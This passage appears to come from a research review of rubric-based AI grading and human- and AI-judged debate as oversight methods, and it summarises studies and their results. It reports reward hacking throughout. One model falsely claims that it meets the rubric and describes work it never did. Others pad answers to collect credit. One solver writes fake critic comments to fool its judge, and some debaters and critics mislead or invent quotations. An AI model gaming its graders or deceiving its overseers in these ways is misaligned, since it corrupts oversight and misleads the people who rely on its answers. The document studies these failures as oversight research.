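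Longer answers may also help explain the fall in factual correctness, because the judges' scale counted errors rather than measuring the share of claims that were false. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of their claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). Training seems to have taught the model to say more at much the same rate of error, though a patient reading the answer would still come across more mistakes.

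The rubrics mostly rewarded the model for saying more. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight was on presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including something. Almost half of the total weight was for making a specific statement, and another 18% was for listing things such as symptoms. Criteria that required the answer to be correct, or to avoid something, carried only 8.6%. The lawyers' rubrics in *JudgmentBench* similarly emphasized coverage.

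During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. This fits the idea that presence-based criteria caused the padding, but the researchers did not train a second model on a more balanced rubric, so the evidence is only correlational. They also ran each set-up only once, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between runs.

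The strong verifier helped. With the weak one, overall quality fell more than twice as far in medicine and about five times as far in science. But even with the strong verifier, the trained model in science won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons against the original model.

### Claims of compliance and quoted evidence

A model can also earn credit by stating that its answer meets the rubric. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a model first trained to copy answers from a larger model, which could see the rubric and had instructions to maximise the score. After reinforcement learning, the smaller model responded to a physics problem by describing a derivation it never gave. It added that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that "the response meets the rubric criteria". The verifier gave this answer full marks and gave 0.648 to another model's answer,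 which contained actual formulas.

By step 600, a keyword search flagged such language in 75.2% of the first model's answers. The researchers had the same verifier mark the flagged answers again, with an instruction not to give credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The second model had written its own drafts and learned from the larger model's word-by-word predictions on them, instead of copying finished answers. The search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and its average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

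For their final evaluation, the researchers also required GPT-4o-mini to quote the passage that met each content criterion, and they checked that the quoted words appeared in the answer. The same evaluation included the instruction to ignore claims of compliance, so its scores don't show how much the quotations contributed. Requiring quotations could plausibly prevent many of the cases in which Mahmoud and colleagues' verifiers gave credit for content that wasn't there.

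Neither measure served as a training reward, and a model trained against one might learn to exploit it. In another run, when the researchers removed the instruction to maximise the score in the larger model's prompt, the smaller model learned to write outlines that earned credit without the content. A quotation also proves only that the words are in the answer, so the false sentence about the Earth's distance is as easy to quote as a true one.

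### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed rubric is easy to exploit because the same shortcut earns reward at every training step. Many checklists reuse items such as "well-organised", so a model that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary gets credit for that item on every prompt. They propose ignoring a random selection of criteria at each step. All the answers to a prompt are graded on the same reduced rubric, which keeps the comparison fair, and evaluation uses the full rubric.

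Suppose two answers each beat the average for their prompt by six points, one through a single criterion worth six points and the other through six criteria worth one point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average three points. But the first answer's lead is either six or zero, while the second's is between two and four about 78% of the time. Answers that are better on many criteria therefore get a steadier signal than answers that exploit one. The researchers offer this as an intuition and have not shown that it explains their results.

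They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark test answers during training. The table shows the scores Claude gave, in per cent, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Model size and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
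| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropping 30–50% of the criteria worked best. When 60% were dropped, the largest model's medical score was half a point lower than when none were, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered the question. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers lowered the same score to 27.0.

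Dropout mainly slows the decline in scores. The largest model's best science score was 67.5 without dropout and 69.8 with half of the criteria dropped. By step 600, the run without dropout had lost 21.5 points and the run with it had lost 16.4. A developer who could recognise the peak and stop training there would gain more than dropout provides, but finding the peak requires regular marking by an expensive judge or a signal like the one Mahmoud and colleagues propose.

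Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. The researchers therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the late scores further in both subjects and at every model size. Random omission still can't add a penalty for false claims if the rubric lacks one.

### Testing a criterion on contrasted answers

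Some criteria should not be in a rubric. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, give an example in which the right answer is "Canberra" and the rubric has one criterion for correctness and two for style. If the criteria have equal weights, a wrong answer in the required style scores two out of three, while a plain "Canberra" scores one.

The system tests whether meeting a proposed criterion makes answers better. An AI model first writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits it so that it no longer does. Next, it writes the best answer it can without meeting the criterion, then edits that one to meet it. The system keeps the criterion only if, in both comparisons, an AI judge prefers the version that meets it. The second comparison is necessary because removing something from an answer often damages it. Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and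 the proposed criterion demands at least two separate steps of reasoning. Cutting the steps from an answer that meets the criterion leaves a bare "29", which looks worse. But an answer that says in one step that only 29 is not divisible by 3 is already good, and splitting that step in two adds nothing.

The researchers used the resulting rubrics to choose the better of two answers in nine sets of test questions where the better answer was known. The choices were correct 79.2% of the time on average, compared with 71.1% for rubrics a model wrote in one attempt and 76.0% for the best rival method. Without the second comparison, accuracy fell to 76.1%.

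Training on the rubrics also raised Qwen2.5-7B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, from 29.1% to 31.9% with the one-attempt rubrics and to 38.5% with the tested ones. On BiGGen-Bench, the tested rubrics did no better than the best alternative.

In this method, an AI judge decides which version of an answer is better, and the researchers acknowledge that it may be wrong about answers it can't verify, such as complex code. If the judge likes needless headings, a criterion that demands headings could pass both comparisons. Judging answers still seems much safer than judging the rubric's wording. When the researchers added a plausible but harmful criterion to HealthBench rubrics, one model identified the better rubric 40% of the time from the rubrics' text and 91% of the time from answers written to fit them.

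### Penalties for errors and padding

The most direct response to Mahmoud and colleagues' findings would be to add criteria that penalise false claims and irrelevant material. Every weight in their training data was positive. They suggest targeted negative criteria as a next step but did not test them. According to *Rubric Dropout*, an earlier system called RIFL adds a fixed set of negative criteria for known failures, which take extra work to write.

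HealthBench offers some indirect evidence, because about 22.5% of the weight in its rubrics concerns correctness or things to avoid. Leaving out ties, judges with and without the rubric chose the same model on 58.5% of HealthBench prompts, compared with 27.8% of prompts with the original rubrics. The prompts were different, though, so the balance of the criteria may not explain the higher agreement.

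A small penalty for a false claim may not change which answer wins. In the winter example, the padded answer gains 6 points from its extra details, so the short answer wins only if the penalty is more than 6 points. If the verifier detects the error only half the time, the penalty has to exceed 12 for the short answer to win on average. But with a penalty of 13, a blank answer would get 13 points out of 24 for making no false claim, while the padded answer would get 11 when the verifier detects the error. Very heavy penalties can therefore train a model to say as little as possible.

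Negative criteria may also be harder to apply fairly. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that AI judges favour their own answers even on criteria that a program can check. 97% of GPT-5's verdicts on computer code were right, but it wrongly passed its own failures about 20 times as often as failures by unrelated models. On HealthBench, the bias affected negative criteria more than positive ones. A majority vote among judges from different companies reduced the bias but didn't remove it. A model used to grade its own successor may be especially likely to miss faults that the two share.

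### Exam answers that gained nothing from length

Rubric marking does not always favour long answers. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, most of them with an official answer and a marking scheme. Two AI models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered the questions and then marked all the answers. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 520 characters per answer and GPT-5.6 Luna about 230, yet they averaged 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks respectively. At high effort, Luna's answers scored 0.055 higher than Sonnet's, although they were less than half as long.

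Lin then removed parts of the rubric for twelve of the questions. Without the detailed criteria but with the official answer, where one existed, the judges agreed as closely as before (0.888, against 0.880 with the full rubric, where 1 is perfect agreement). When Lin removed the official answer too, agreement dropped to 0.628 and scores rose by 0.074. This hardly affected questions that the judges could work out themselves, such as one in mathematics. A reference answer seems to help most when the judge doesn't know the subject, which is also when the judge is most likely to be impressed by padding.

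The study had no human markers, and comparing two models can't fully separate the effect of length from that of the models' other qualities. The answers also came from models that had not been trained against these rubrics, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues' model could learn what earned credit from thousands of prompts.

Within a single question, longer answers tended to score higher in Lin's data (a typical correlation of 0.60 to 0.74, depending on the judge). Lin attributes this to longer answers covering more of the points in the marking scheme. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so a model in training would encounter this pattern and learn to cover more. That is desirable unless the additions are wrong or irrelevant and the rubric has no way to deduct marks for them.

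### Wording, examples and agreement with people

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested how the presentation of a rubric affects a machine's agreement with human markers. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B marked school essays and AI answers to instructions. The study measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the machine and human rankings are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

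Asking about one criterion at a time often helped. On the instruction-following answers, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.167 when it judged all the criteria together and 0.464 when it judged them separately. It answered "yes" too readily when judging them together. Mahmoud and colleagues' verifiers also marked every criterion in a single pass, but marking the criteria separately on a medical sample changed agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points. The benefit of separate questions evidently depends on the model and the task.

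Examples had mixed effects. For word choice in one set of essays, adding three marked examples and some context to the separate questions raised GPT-4o's agreement from 0.452 to 0.554 but lowered Llama's from 0.547 to 0.507. Splitting a judgement into criteria did not always improve agreement either. On the instruction-following answers, GPT-4o's agreement was higher with a single overall score and no examples (0.536) than with separate criteria.

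Machine judges may also agree with one another for the wrong reasons. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of written reasons. On all seven datasets with graded scales, these judges agreed more with each other than with the human marks. For learners' essays, agreement was 0.38 among the machines, 0.18 between machines and people, and 0.50 among human markers. But on long answers to everyday questions, the machines matched the human marks better than individual markers matched their colleagues.

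When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, although independent mistakes would have matched only about half the time. The human markers had disagreed on many of these cases, so some of the "errors" may be defensible. Still, judges from different companies can share a mistake. The three members of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with one another on 95–97% of criteria, but we can't tell from that figure how often they were all wrong together.

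## AI debates judged by people

Verifiers, essay markers and peer reviewers often miss a false claim when nobody points it out. In an AI debate, the opposing system can help itself win by pointing it out. Irving and Askell proposed experiments on this in 2019, and researchers have since run several with human judges. The earliest found no benefit from debate, but most later ones found some.

### Short arguments that did not help

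*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question had a right answer and a wrong one. For each answer, a paid writer who had read the story wrote a short argument and picked up to three extracts to support it. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, so those defending wrong answers had a reason to mislead.

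The 194 judges had 90 seconds with each story, far too little time to read it. Each time, they saw the story alone, the story with the extracts, or the story with both the extracts and the arguments. They were most accurate with the extracts and no arguments, and least accurate with the story alone.

The writers in the earlier study had worked separately, so nobody answered misleading arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments. Judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

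### Debates about a story the judge can't read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge completely and let the judge decide how many rounds the debate ran. The 19 participants, most of them experienced student debaters, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which were highlighted for the judge.

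After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The researchers scored judges with this formula:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the final probability the judge assigned to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once and says 50% scores −1. One who continues twice and ends up 90% sure scores −0.25 if right and −3.42 if wrong. Over many debates, judges score best by stating their honest confidence and stopping when they are unlikely to learn much from another round.

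Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Each consultant had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer, and consultants defending wrong answers deceived the judge 40% of the time. The average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies, so consultancy judges would have scored better on average by giving each answer a 50% chance at the start.

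Debaters had this advantage even though consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round. A dishonest consultant could leave out the passage that mattered. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 repeated its quotations, often failed to answer its opponent and was poor at defending wrong answers. A consultant that defends wrong answers poorly is unlikely to mislead the judge, so adding an opponent helps little.

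In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) improved AI debaters' arguments by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each one and using a model to select the version most likely to persuade a judge. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help.

The researchers also varied how strongly they selected for persuasiveness, using an AI judge. The judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Selection improved debaters' arguments for right answers more than their arguments for wrong ones, as Irving and Askell had hoped. But developers had trained these models to be honest, and deceptive models might produce different results.

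### Quotations checked by software

The judges in Khan and colleagues' study could not look anything up in the story, so a debater could have invented a passage. Software therefore compared each quotation with the text and marked it as verified if it matched exactly and unverified if it did not. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

Like the American debate rules on evidence, this check catches altered wording but not a genuine quotation that misleads. If a debater quotes a character denying sabotage, the quotation passes even if the character confesses two pages later, so the opponent has to quote the confession.

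Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations contributed by removing them and having GPT-4-Turbo judge the results. Accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Accuracy was highest when the debaters could only quote, without arguing. The researchers kept the arguments because people find them more natural to read.

They did not repeat this test with people, but its result resembles that of Parrish and colleagues, whose human judges did best with extracts and no arguments. In both experiments, each side chose the extracts that helped its own answer. Much of a debate's benefit to a judge may therefore come from two opponents searching the same text for evidence, while their explanations may add little or even hinder the judge.

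### COVID-19 claims and judges with opinions

Michael and colleagues' debates were about the plots of obscure science-fiction stories, so judges were unlikely to have strong feelings about the answers. In 91% of the debates, the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55%. Judges of real-world questions often begin with an opinion, and they may accept whichever argument agrees with it.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, answering before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. The AI systems had relevant sources to cite, and participants could ask them questions. Debate and consultancy each had 448 sessions.

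| Judges | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The paper's summary describes the benefit of debate as largest for mainstream judges, at 15.2 points, which is the gap between their accuracy after debate and after consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The gap is wider for mainstream judges because their accuracy fell after consultancy. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, they kept it 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptical judges. Sceptical judges were 4.7 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

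The two groups began with similar accuracy because a person's general view doesn't determine their accuracy on every specific claim. Someone who believes that masks work might wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Each participant judged several claims, so the 896 sessions provide less independent evidence than sessions with 896 different people would have.

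### Ten unfamiliar scientific topics

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on subjects they were unlikely to know well. The study analysed decisions by 507 people, each in one of five experiments. It covered ten topics, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and quantum computers, with ten pairs of statements on each. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded early research into such flights and then dropped the idea as unworkable.

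Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that someone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft or that no one ever had. Roughly equal numbers held right and wrong general beliefs. Where the split was uneven, the researchers randomly removed some responses from the larger group. Participants then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, they chose and rated their confidence again.

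Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each other. Each had three turns of at most 100 words, and they wrote at the same time, so neither could see the other's current turn. Each debate had two versions, with the debaters in opposite orders. The main results come from 92 people who read a debate and 80 who used a consultant.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 of 92 (41.3%) | 41 of 80 (51.3%) |
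| Right after | 53 of 92 (57.6%) | 39 of 80 (48.8%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence before | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence after | 68 | 73 |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Consultancy left people slightly less accurate but much more confident.

The first answers show that the debate group knew less at the start, and that those who changed their minds mostly changed them in the right direction. The researchers could not have learned this from the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8%. On its own, a nine-point gap between groups this small could easily be chance, or could mean that more people in the debate group knew the answer before they read anything.

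But the low starting point makes the gain harder to interpret. With 54 of the 92 people wrong at first, even random changes of mind would have raised accuracy. If the 23 people who switched had done so at random, about 13 or 14 would have moved to the right answer and 9 or 10 away from it. In fact, 19 moved to the right answer and 4 moved away, so random switching probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

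The final accuracy is also low. If 92 people answered by tossing a coin, there would be about a 9% chance that 53 or more of them were right. Debate helped these judges recover from a bad start, but the result is weak evidence that they ended up doing better than guessing. In the experiments with hidden stories, by contrast, judges were right well over 80% of the time.

The accuracy of people with the wrong general belief improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but more than half of them were still wrong at the end. The accuracy of those with the right belief improved from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is significant on its own. The consultancy group had a larger share of people with the right general belief (60%, against 51%), which helps explain its higher starting accuracy.

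In another experiment, 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The researchers still see this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions.

### Three votes and a discussion

Among the protocols with human judges, combining people's answers gave the highest accuracy. After collecting the answers, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three, whose members had read the same debate but never met.

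With a simple majority vote, the share of groups with the right answer rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence can overturn a majority. If two people choose the false statement with confidence of 40 and 45, and one chooses the true statement with 90, the true statement wins by 90 to 85. Weighted votes gave the right answer in 45.8% of groups before the debate and 65.3% after it, which was only two more groups than the simple majority after the debate.

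Part of the larger gain from voting is arithmetic, because a majority vote makes judges who are usually right more accurate and judges who are usually wrong less accurate. Suppose each person independently has a 45% chance of being right before a debate and a 60% chance after it. A majority of three would be right 42.5% of the time before and 64.8% after, so a gain of 15 points becomes one of 22. Khan and colleagues saw both effects with an AI judge. Taking the majority of its repeated verdicts raised accuracy in debates and slightly lowered it in consultancies.

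People who were confident after reading a debate were more likely to be right. Those with confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% of the time for all debate readers. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges who were at least 75% sure after a debate were right 94% of the time. But the consultancy group became 16 points more confident without becoming more accurate, so an organiser shouldn't rely on confidence without checking what produced it.

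Discussing a debate did not clearly make judges more accurate. In one experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, people discussed the debate with two AI models, and their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

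### AI models as judges of the same debates

Replacing the human judges with AI models would make oversight much cheaper. Carro and colleagues tried this with models that score lower than Claude Opus 4.5 on standard tests. Debate significantly improved only one of the five larger models, GPT-5.2, which rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite significant. Debate did not significantly help any of the three small open models, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

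The larger models probably gained little because they could already answer most of the questions correctly. Their training data likely covered quantum computers and supersonic flight, so a debate could add little new information but could still lead them to abandon a correct answer. Khan and colleagues' AI judges had no access to the story. They were right 48% of the time unaided and 76% after a debate, which fits the idea that debate helps most when it supplies missing information. The small models had more to learn but may have been too weak to tell good arguments from bad ones.

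Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold either the right or the wrong general belief. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained 7 and 10 points from debate. Claude Sonnet 4 instead moved towards whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the right belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the wrong one. The researchers had told it to answer from the assigned viewpoint but to change its answer if the debate gave strong reasons. It may have put more weight on the first part, so these results don't necessarily show that it was closed-minded.

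Panels of AI judges rarely did better than single ones. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, and they were more likely to switch when their own answer was right than when it was wrong. But discussion helped panels of seven judges drawn from different models, whose accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges were also assigned different personal backgrounds, so the mixture of models may not explain the gain.

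### An advantage of about ten points

The four studies with positive results tested different people on different questions, but the gap between debate and consultancy was similar in all of them.

| Study | Questions | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (human debaters) | Hidden stories | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | Hidden stories | 88% | 78% |
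| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar science | 58% | 49% |

The match may be partly luck, and Michael and colleagues found no such gap with GPT-4. Consultancy is also easy to beat, because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. A normal AI assistant is right more than half the time on many questions, and someone who simply believed it might do as well as a debate judge. These experiments show that an opponent protects people from an adviser who may be lying, but not that debate works better than a good adviser.

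### Presentation and speaking order

Judges can become more accurate on average and still be swayed by presentation. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that among 369 judges, changes in presentation moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong.

An effect of that size matters when debate itself adds only seven points, as it did for Rahman and colleagues. A judge who would normally choose the true side 70% of the time might choose it about 61% of the time if only the false side used such changes, and about 79% if only the true side did. Results from different experiments may not combine this simply, and the effects might cancel if both sides used the changes. But a debater who can gain nine points without better evidence has less reason to look for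 it.

Judges may not realise when style sways them. When Michael and colleagues looked for the causes of wrong verdicts in their debates, they blamed rhetoric and style in only 8% of cases. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. But the researchers relied on transcripts and participants' feedback, and a judge swayed by a confident tone would probably say that the argument seemed stronger.

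Speaking order also affects verdicts. Liu and colleagues' judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite bias in an AI judge, which favoured the debater who spoke second and could answer the other's latest argument. The debaters in the 2026 study therefore wrote simultaneously.

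### Which features raised accuracy

These debates have several features that resemble grading rules, such as length limits and quotation checks. A developer who copied all of them might reproduce the gain without knowing which were necessary.

| Feature | Evidence that it makes judges more accurate |
|---|---|
| Word limits | AI judges favoured longer arguments. None of these studies compared human judges with and without a limit |
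| Swapped order | Prevents a fixed advantage for one side, but isn't expected to improve anyone's judgement |
| Checked quotations | Removing quotations made AI judges less accurate. Extracts helped people in 2022, but nobody tested the checking itself |
| Pooled votes | Groups were more accurate after a debate than before it, but the researchers formed them afterwards from existing answers |

Swapping the order of the arguments can make an experiment fair, but it doesn't make the judges more accurate or less biased. If judges are right 63% of the time in one order and 41% in the other, using both equally gives an average of 52%, which is a fair measure of their poor judgement.

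In the experiments with hidden stories, the main difference between debate and consultancy was that debaters had an opponent. Both formats had word limits and quotation checks, so these can't explain why debate beat consultancy. Khan and colleagues allowed 900 words in total in each format, and their consultants used the same quotation software as their debaters. The limits and checks may still have made the opponent more effective, since it is hard to refute a lie if the judge can't tell which of two quotations is real.

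Checked quotations don't seem to be essential in every setting, since the judges in the 2026 study improved even though the debaters had no hidden text to quote. Those judges finished about 30 points below Khan and colleagues' judges, but the lack of quotations may have had little to do with the gap because the questions and the people were so different.

Researchers could test the checks by showing the same debates to two randomly chosen groups of people and removing the "verified" marks for one group. This would probably understate the checks' effect, because the debaters had been told that software would check their quotations and might invent far more if it didn't. A full test would need new debates in which the debaters are told that nobody will check.

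## What judges in AI debates are asked to decide

A debater who finds a flaw in an argument hasn't necessarily shown that its conclusion is false. Suppose the question is how many handshakes there are if seven people each shake hands once with everyone else. Ana argues, "Each person shakes six hands, which makes 42. People have two hands, so we halve that and get 21." Ben replies, "The number of hands people have is irrelevant. Ana had no reason to halve 42, so her answer is wrong."

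Ben argued better, because he found a real mistake in Ana's reasoning and she never answered him. A tournament judge, who lets unrebutted claims stand, could reasonably vote for him. But Ana's answer, 21, is correct. Counting six handshakes for each of seven people counts every handshake twice, so she was right to halve 42, even though she gave a bad reason for it. A judge who has to decide whether the answer is correct should vote for Ana.

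The judge's task in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the paper that proposed AI debate, falls in between. The judge decides which debater "gave the most true, useful information". In the handshake debate, that judge would have to weigh Ana's true answer against Ben's true objection.

### Instructions for judging a solution

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, asked the judge only about correctness. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the training reward. The researchers trained one model as both a solver, which answers a mathematics question, and a critic, which argues against the answer. A weaker model was the judge.

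The judge's first instruction was that the solver wins if its original final answer is correct and the critic wins if it isn't. So the critic can't win just by exposing a bad argument, and the solver can't win by improving its answer after the criticism. This makes the judge's job harder, because a judge who notices Ana's mistake about hands still has to work out the number of handshakes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this takes more than spotting one faulty step.

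The researchers also told the judge to ignore persuasive language and to be wary of the critic, because "he's instructed to find flaws, even if the solution is correct". That wasn't quite true, since the critic's default instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. But training made the warning accurate, because the critic got a higher reward when the judge rejected an answer. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later.

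Under the last instruction, the solver could use standard undergraduate facts without proof, but the judge had to mark a solution incorrect if it relied on an advanced theorem or a published solution without proving it in full. Kenton and colleagues warned the judge that the solver might cite results that don't exist. The solver therefore bears the burden of proof even if the critic doesn't object.

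The rule on outside results can conflict with the first instruction. A solver that reaches the right answer through a real but advanced theorem should win under the first instruction but lose under this rule. The researchers compared verdicts with an answer key, so they would have counted a judge who enforced the rule in such a case as wrong.

### Whether the debate or the instructions helped

The questions resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school pupils. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could answer about 67% of the test questions itself. The solver, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution. If six favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In some comparison runs the solver had no critic, and in others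 an answer key replaced the judge.

| Source of the training reward | Peak accuracy on test questions |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Adding a critic raised accuracy by two percentage points, closing about 45% of the gap between the ordinary judge and the answer key. This gain is small and comes from four runs with a critic and three without. The difference later in training matters more. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but fell without one, even though the reward kept rising. With a critic, a developer who has no answer key wouldn't need to guess when to stop training.

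The solver without a critic learned to write comments as if it were the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. In one problem, a secretary always types the letter on top of a pile. Nine letters arrive during the day, the secretary has typed the eighth by lunchtime, and the solver had to work out how many orders are possible for typing the rest after lunch. It answered 128 because it assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 first after lunch. The correct number is 704, since the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch or may receive it after typing some of the others. The solver added, "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws." Bob was the critic's name, but this run had no critic, and the judge accepted the answer.

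That judge also had instructions to ignore persuasive language and reject unproved outside results. These evidently weren't enough to prevent this kind of reward hacking. But Kenton and colleagues used nearly the same instructions in every run with a judge, so their experiment can't show whether the instructions helped or whether debate would have worked without them. To find out, they would need to train with and without a critic under each of two sets of instructions.

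The experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of debate either. In the debate runs, the researchers made the model learn more slowly to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning alone might have delayed the reward hacking. The runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so they didn't test this possibility.

A second experiment gives debate more support. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts were then most reliable when the solver could reply to the critic, less reliable when the solver could not reply, and least reliable without a critic. The quality of the arguments did not improve in the same way. The critic invented quotations from the solution, and the solver replied with accusations and text in capital letters.

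Kenton and colleagues also tried asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions. In this preliminary test, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time. The researchers attribute this to the judge preferring solutions for reasons other than correctness. A judge asked whether each solution is correct can also reject both when both are wrong.

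### Judges who accept wrong answers

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied judges' verdicts without training any models on them. A strong model answered programming problems or visual puzzles, and a critic agreed or disagreed with each answer. A weaker judge, which could see the whole problem, then decided whether the answer was correct. The consultancy condition had no critic. Because the consultant defended its own answer instead of an assigned one, consultancy is harder to beat here than in the experiments with human judges.

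The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of one score for identifying correct answers and another for identifying incorrect ones. A judge that accepts every answer scores badly, even if most answers are correct. Debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points for three of the five pairings of solver and judge. The changes for the other two, 1.4 and −0.2 points, were not significant.

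The table shows the judges' two kinds of error as percentages of all tasks. Debate improved macro-F1 for the first three pairings.

| Solver and judge | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy | Wrong answers accepted, debate | Right answers rejected, consultancy | Right answers rejected, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 18.3 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 27.7 | 18.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
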